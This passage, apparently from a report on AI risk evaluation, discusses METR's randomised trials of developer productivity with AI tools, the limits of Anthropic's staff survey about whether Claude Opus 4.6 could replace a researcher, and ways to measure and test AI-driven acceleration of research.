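METR had a further reason to distrust the survey. In early 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, so the difference in average time could be attributed to the tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2 to 39%).

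The tools have improved since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both results were consistent with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably now speeding developers up, but it could no longer measure by how much with this design.

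The first trial is therefore poor evidence about the effect of current tools, but still good evidence that skilled people can badly misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic's respondents estimated productivity gains from Opus 4.6 ranging from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may be real, since their jobs differ, but the survey had no measured times to check the estimates against.

The developers in the trial overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their view that Opus 4.6 could not replace a colleague would be more convincing, because even people inclined to overrate the model thought it fell short. But the trial asked developers about time they had already spent, while Anthropic asked its staff to predict what engineers could get a model to do within three months. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions when people had not used the model for long.

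### Faster research without full replacement

METR's review also questioned whether the survey was right to ask about replacing a junior researcher. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously, yet every respondent could still answer "no" to a question about replacement.

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's products and that AI had made research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Six months earlier, staff had reported doubling their own output, which is compatible with a smaller gain in research overall. If AI halves the time for tasks that take up 60% of a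 project's time, the whole project takes 70% as long and is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists a separate threshold for such acceleration, AI R&D-5. A model crosses it if it can dramatically increase the rate of "effective scaling", roughly the pace at which AI models improve. Anthropic had only begun to measure this, by looking at how its staff used Claude Code and how productive its developers were.

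Detecting this kind of change takes a company-wide study, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A researcher whose experiments now take three days instead of five may not know whether the whole company is moving faster, or whether the next model will arrive sooner as a result. Anthropic also compares the performance of its successive models. Its February risk report estimated, with low confidence, that the rate of progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR's spring review suggested also tracking how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research.

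Staff judgement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic tested it. Before a new model is available, staff could list real week-long projects and estimate the chance that it will complete each one without help. Anthropic could then run the model on all of them. If staff had given an average chance of 10% and the model completed 30%, Anthropic would know that they had underestimated it, and could allow for this when it next asked them whether a model was ready to replace a colleague.
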